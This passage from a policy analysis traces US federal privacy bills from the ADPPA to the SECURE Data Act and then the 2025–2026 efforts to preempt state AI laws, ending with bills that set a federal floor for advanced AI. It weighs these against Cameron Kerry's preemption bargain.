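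Some of the opposition's claims were plainly overstated. Californians for Consumer Privacy told Pelosi that people who came to California for abortions could use the state's privacy law to protect their searches and locations from police at home, "but not if ADPPA passes". Kerry pointed out that California's protection against such demands was in its penal code, which the ADPPA wouldn't have preempted. The CCPA itself lets companies cooperate with police voluntarily, whereas the federal bill allowed this only where a statute authorized it. (Kerry made a slip of his own. He attributed the phrase "Trojan horse" to the state agency's August letter, but it comes from the campaign group's September one, Californians for Consumer Privacy's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022).)

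Opponents also cited existing federal laws that leave some room for stronger state laws. Soltani's letter listed HIPAA, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and laws on telemarketing calls and video rental records. In July he had also pointed to the Clean Air Act and the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation. In committee, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the ADPPA that would have preserved any state law giving consumers "greater" protection than the federal act. The committee rejected it, and only Californians voted for it.

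Kerry replied that the earlier privacy laws each governed a single sector, often with narrow requirements, while the ADPPA would have covered nearly the whole economy. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a broader law should leave states less room. The Clean Air Act covers most industries and generally lets states be stricter, with new cars as the main exception. Kerry preferred to compare the ADPPA to the Fair Credit Reporting Act because that act preempts state law, while Soltani cited it as setting a floor for state laws. Both were partly right, because the act generally leaves state laws in place unless they are inconsistent with it, but since 1996 it has also barred states from regulating a list of subjects.

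Kerry also replied that it is hard to judge which of two broad laws gives "greater" protection. The quarrel over the comparison chart is an example. He quoted Jessica Rich, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who had applied a similar test under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and found that it "can be unmanageable in practice". She also asked whether a court or an agency should decide.

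This criticism of Eshoo's wording is fair if a judge has to rank whole laws. Comparing single provisions is often easier, since a rule requiring permission clearly protects people more than an opt-out. Some cases would still be hard, such as comparing a state right to refuse automated decisions with a federal duty to test algorithms for bias. But Kerry's 2020 sunset required the same judgment, because it allowed later state laws only if they gave "greater protection", and the FTC could settle some disputes. The same arrangement could have made a floor more workable in 2022.

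### The argument about votes

Kerry also wrote that, regardless of the merits, a floor was "not a realistic option", because it would probably end the bipartisan support that had carried the bill so far. Schakowsky, one of the bill's sponsors, had called the idea "a poison pill" in committee. Kerry thought giving states more latitude might lose every Republican vote and perhaps some Democratic ones, since a coalition of centrist House Democrats had endorsed the bill and wanted a strong national standard.

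The vote on Eshoo's amendment supports Kerry, at least about the committee. If no Democrat from outside California would vote for a federal floor, Republicans were unlikely to. But in 2022 Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, decided whether the full House would vote on the bill, so Kerry's political test also counted against a ceiling.

In late August, 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups urged Pelosi to hold a vote (EPIC, *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022). In her public answer on September 1, she praised the committee and, as ACA International (2022) reported, credited Democrats with winning consumers the right to seek damages in court. But she sided with California's officials on preemption. Orrick's *Pelosi cites preemption concerns in federal privacy bill* (2022) quotes her as calling it "imperative" that California keep "offering and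 enforcing the nation's strongest privacy rights".

Kerry still hoped for a vote in the weeks after the November election and expected the House to pass the bill if Pelosi allowed one. Pelosi never allowed a vote, and passage in the Senate would still have been uncertain because Cantwell had not agreed to the text. The House committee formally reported the bill on December 30, and it expired with that Congress a few days later.

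California's governor, attorney general and privacy agency wrote to the new Congress in February 2023, again asking for a federal floor on privacy protections. Before Republicans took over the House, Kerry had called it "a fair bet" that any privacy bill they wrote would protect people less and preempt more.

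## Privacy bills and proposals to bar state AI laws, 2023 to 2026

The ADPPA expired just as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, was turning Congress's attention to AI. In *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, Kerry (2023) argued that Congress didn't have to start from scratch, because the ADPPA already limited the personal data companies could feed into AI systems, banned discriminatory uses of that data, and made companies assess their algorithms. He admitted that people could accuse him of seeing privacy legislation as the solution to every technology problem. He offered the bill as a baseline for the uses of AI most likely to affect individuals, and didn't claim it would settle how to control increasingly capable machines.

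### How the ADPPA would have regulated algorithms

The bill would have required a "large data holder", a company with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data from at least five million people or devices, to carry out an impact assessment of any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm". The company would have had to complete the first assessment within two years and repeat it annually, describing the algorithm's design, uses, training data, outputs and risks. Other companies would have had to do only a "design evaluation" of an algorithm's structure and inputs. Companies would have had to send both kinds of report to the FTC, but could have chosen whether to publish even a summary.

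The committee's text required a company that "knowingly develops" an algorithm to evaluate it. Kerry wanted the duty to fall on any company that "employs" one. If a mid-sized property company bought a program that scores rental applicants, for example, the committee's text would have required the software vendor, but not the property company, to evaluate the program. Kerry accepted that a buyer might not be able to learn much about how the software works, but thought the buyer should still have to examine it.

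His other changes to the bill's scope mostly narrowed it. The definition of a covered algorithm included any that "facilitates human decision-making", which Kerry thought would catch tools that leave people firmly in charge. He wanted it to cover only consequential decisions, such as those on housing, jobs and health care, with a general phrase for other serious effects on people's opportunities and well-being. He also preferred wording from a California bill, under which the algorithm would have to be "a controlling factor" in the decision. He didn't discuss the risk in that wording. If an agent at the property company glances at each score before signing the rejection letter, the company can say the agent controlled the decision.

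On measurement, Kerry wanted companies to test what their algorithms do before and after putting them to use. For the rental program, that would mean checking each time whether it turns down qualified applicants of one race more often than those of other races. He suggested that the bill refer companies to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. Following the guide wouldn't protect a company from enforcement.

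He also wanted companies to disclose how they use personal data in algorithmic decisions and the logic behind those decisions. He had pointed out for years that people don't read privacy policies, and he conceded that few would read these disclosures either. But he argued that they would still be useful, because the FTC can act against a company whose conduct doesn't match its public statements.

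Kerry didn't discuss preemption in the article, but his amendments would have affected it. The ADPPA would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions, so more detailed federal rules on algorithms would probably have displaced more state ones. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that makes companies assess high-risk AI systems, and a company could have argued that the ADPPA already covered such assessments. The state could have replied that its law was a civil rights law, which the savings clause preserved. State laws on AI systems that don't use personal data would have stayed in force either way. Kerry's privacy plan was therefore also a limited plan to replace state AI laws with federal rules.

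### Two more privacy bills

By March 2024, with no comprehensive privacy bill before Congress, Kerry found it "hard to sustain optimism". He suggested that the House might attach one to a more popular bill, most likely a Senate bill on children's online safety. An AI bill could also have included privacy rules, though AI legislation was further from passing, and he called both ideas long shots.

Kerry's *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026) describes the privacy bill that soon followed. Cantwell, who had refused to support the ADPPA, agreed with McMorris Rodgers on a new version, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). A House subcommittee approved it in May 2024, and the full committee scheduled a vote for June 27. Some Republicans objected to the bill's civil rights provision, so McMorris Rodgers dropped it and lost the support of Democrats and many advocacy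 groups. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed letting individuals sue. House Republican leaders made it known that they wouldn't take up the bill, and the committee never voted.

Kerry blamed the failure of both the ADPPA and the APRA on the two endgame issues, preemption and private lawsuits. That is true of the ADPPA, but by his own account the APRA broke down at least as much over discrimination, which he had classified in 2019 as a "hard" issue rather than an endgame one.

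In April 2026, Republicans on the House committee released the SECURE Data Act, which they had written without Democrats. Kerry thought its main provisions were pieced together from existing state laws and came close to their "lowest common denominator". The bill would override state laws that relate "to the provisions of this Act", which is broader than the ADPPA's wording. In the decision behind the narrow reading of "covering", the Supreme Court said that a federal rule has to do more than "relate to" a subject to cover it.

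Kerry also found the bill's data minimization rule weak. It would limit companies to data relevant to their purposes "as disclosed to the consumer", much like the California test he had called circular in 2022. Under this rule, the maker of a flashlight app could list marketing among its purposes and then record which other apps are on the phone. People could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated profiling, and companies would need consent for sensitive data. Kerry called reliance on pop-ups and check boxes "thin protection". Maryland and Connecticut have adopted stricter limits closer to the ADPPA's, and the bill would probably override them.

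The bill has no private right of action. It bans discrimination that already violates federal civil rights laws, but it bars the FTC from enforcing that ban. Kerry did like its binding codes of conduct, which companies could use to show compliance. The idea came from the Obama administration's privacy bill. His main conclusion was that no comprehensive bill had much chance without a grand bargain, and that "broad-brush preemption" made that bargain harder to reach.

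The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, defended the bill, as did business groups at a subcommittee hearing on June 3. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) quotes Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, who said small businesses were struggling with differing state rules and called the bill's model "proven". Supporters counted 22 states with privacy laws. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that they presented the bill as a commonsense extension of those laws, while opponents called it a weak framework that favored companies.

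The defense is partly persuasive. People in the other 28 states would gain rights they don't have, and most states with privacy laws chose a model like this one, so their residents would lose little. But Maryland and California would lose more. Kerry's bargain would have required a justification for that, and the defense doesn't include one.

The hearing, which Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) also covered, appears to be the latest formal action on the bill. Unless Congress passes it, the bill will expire in early January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Kerry had suggested in April that such a change in control might push Republicans to settle during the final weeks of the session, while the prospect of two more years of a Republican president's veto might lead Democrats to negotiate. He added that similar incentives hadn't worked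 before.

Kerry's 2024 idea of attaching privacy rules to a children's bill has made slightly more progress. Later in June, key House members agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions to a children's internet safety bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). Kerry had hoped for a much more ambitious children's bill that would protect the privacy of all Americans.

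### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Congress considered a much blunter form of preemption for AI. A provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large Republican budget bill, would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the provision applied to laws that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to Gundani (2025), it was meant to make rules consistent among the states and give Congress time to develop a national framework. The House approved this version in May.

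The moratorium had exceptions for laws that promote AI development and for generally applicable laws. A ban on racial discrimination in housing applies to landlords however they choose tenants, so a state could still have enforced it against the property company with the scoring program. But the state couldn't have enforced a law requiring the company to test the program for bias, because that law singles out automated decisions. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* gives Colorado's AI law as an example of one the moratorium would have blocked. Californians would have kept their general right to delete data, but the moratorium would probably have blocked a right their privacy agency was working on, to opt out of automated decisions.

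In the Senate, negotiators discussed a five-year version tied to federal broadband money. It would have let states apply general laws to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). AI companies could have used that phrase to argue against even ordinary consumer protection law. The compromise failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Tillis cast the only vote to keep it. In 2019, he and Blackburn had both spoken in favor of preempting state privacy laws.

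The moratorium had more support than the vote margin suggests. Cruz had led the effort to get it through the Senate, as the Center for American Progress recounts, and he too voted to remove it after the compromise failed. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defense bill.

Kerry has said very little in public about any of this. His one clear remark on preempting state AI laws is in his April 2026 article on the SECURE Data Act, which mentions that Cruz had "proposed a blanket 10-year moratorium on any state legislation" on AI. "Blanket" is an overstatement, because the proposal had exceptions. The word suggests disapproval, but Kerry was listing reasons to doubt that Congress would compromise on privacy, so the remark is mainly about Cruz as a negotiator. Kerry's contribution to *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*,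 a 2025 Brookings collection of reactions, was about "sovereign AI", the push by other countries for AI under their own control. Brookings also published a commentary by someone else on how a moratorium could stall the states' progress.

### The executive order and the June 2026 draft

The attempt to bar state AI laws through the defense bill failed, as the legal research group LawAI had expected. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* describes its main parts: a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, steps to withhold broadband and other federal funds from states with "onerous" ones, and a call for federal legislation. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so this one depended on persuading judges or putting financial pressure on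 states.

The first test came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's AI law. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but the state gave way so quickly that the case is little evidence of how a contested one would end.

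In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it contained substantial federal rules. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The draft defines catastrophic risks as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost developers up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

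In return, states would lose laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They would keep laws on how people deploy and use AI, along with general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives two California laws as examples of what the draft would preempt. One requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The other, which the draft would preempt only in part, requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.

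Her office also wrote that the draft would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced models. Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper found in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt all three laws.

Kerry hasn't applied his 2020 privacy formula to any of these proposals, so the comparison in this table is an inference from that formula rather than his stated view.

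| | Kerry's privacy formula, 2020 | AI moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal rules in return** | Broad limits on data use | None | Safety plans, audits and incident reports for large developers |
| **State laws that fall** | Those "inconsistent" with the act | Those that single out AI | Those that specifically regulate model development |
| **Who enforces the federal rules** | The FTC, state attorneys general and individuals | No rules to enforce | The federal and state attorneys general |
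| **End of the limit on states** | Stronger new laws allowed after eight years | Ten years | Three years |

The moratorium fails the most basic condition because Congress offered nothing in exchange. It is gentler than the 2020 formula in one respect, since states could have resumed enforcing their old laws after ten years instead of having to pass them again. But Congress can make a temporary limit permanent before it ends, as it did with its 1996 limits on state credit reporting laws.

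The June draft looks much more like Kerry's bargain. Its sunset is shorter than his and has a similar purpose, which Trahan's office described as "forcing Congress to remain engaged". But it would not replace every state requirement it preempts with a federal one. The federal reporting rules would apply only to the most advanced developers, so smaller ones would no longer have to publish anything about their training data. Voluntary standards would replace the watermarking requirement.

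The line between developing and using a model would also be hard to draw. If a state barred chatbots from giving children instructions for self-harm, the rule would regulate what a product does in use. But a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue that the state was regulating development. Courts would have much the same difficulty applying the word "inconsistent" in Kerry's formula.

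Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, opposed the draft, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Kerry has set a similar condition for privacy since 2018. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

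### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption over the next seven weeks. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state law only on the catastrophic risks the bill addresses. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill, according to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Although the release comes from one of the bill's sponsors, the group's change of position is decent evidence for Kerry's view that some advocates will accept preemption if it is narrow and the federal rules are strong.

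In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a broader compromise. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4, the three main bills on advanced AI had all dropped preemption of stronger state laws. The bills are a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to stop dangerous models. The paper calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". A federal floor, which Kerry had dismissed as unrealistic for privacy in 2022, is now the leading approach for AI.

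Kerry may still be right about the votes. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Obernolte, who had praised the July bill for giving developers "clear rules of the road", has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues don't say whether preemption is the reason. If it is, these bills face the problem Kerry saw in 2022, even under a Democratic Congress, because President Trump would still have to sign them.

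### Two lessons from the privacy laws

By contrast, the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, argues that state privacy laws multiplied until a federal deal became impossible, and that Congress should pause state AI laws before the same thing happens with AI.

Kerry agrees with much of the diagnosis. In 2019 he predicted that California's law could obstruct a preemptive federal law unless that law gave broader protection. In 2024, with 14 states involved, he wrote that each new law adds to the demand for a single national standard but also gives another state's delegation in Congress something to defend. In 2026 he was more pessimistic. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had been willing to support a preemptive federal law at least as strong as his state's, but with 20 state laws in place Kerry expected fewer officials to accept any loss of protection.

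The history offers only weak support for an early pause. Before 2018 no state had a general privacy law, and Congress didn't pass one either, partly because companies had little reason to want it. The ADPPA came closest to passing, in 2022, when five states had such laws. That suggests a federal deal needs enough state laws to push companies to bargain, but not so many that most members of Congress have one to protect. This is only one case, though, and other things changed after 2022, including control of the House. Even in 2022, one state's objections were enough to stop the bill, and the APRA collapsed two years later, mostly over civil rights and lawsuits.

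A pause would also have deprived Congress of state laws to use as models. The governors of California and New York signed their states' laws on advanced AI after the Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, and less than a year later Obernolte and Trahan based much of their draft on those laws. Neither governor would have had much reason to sign a law that could not be enforced for ten years.
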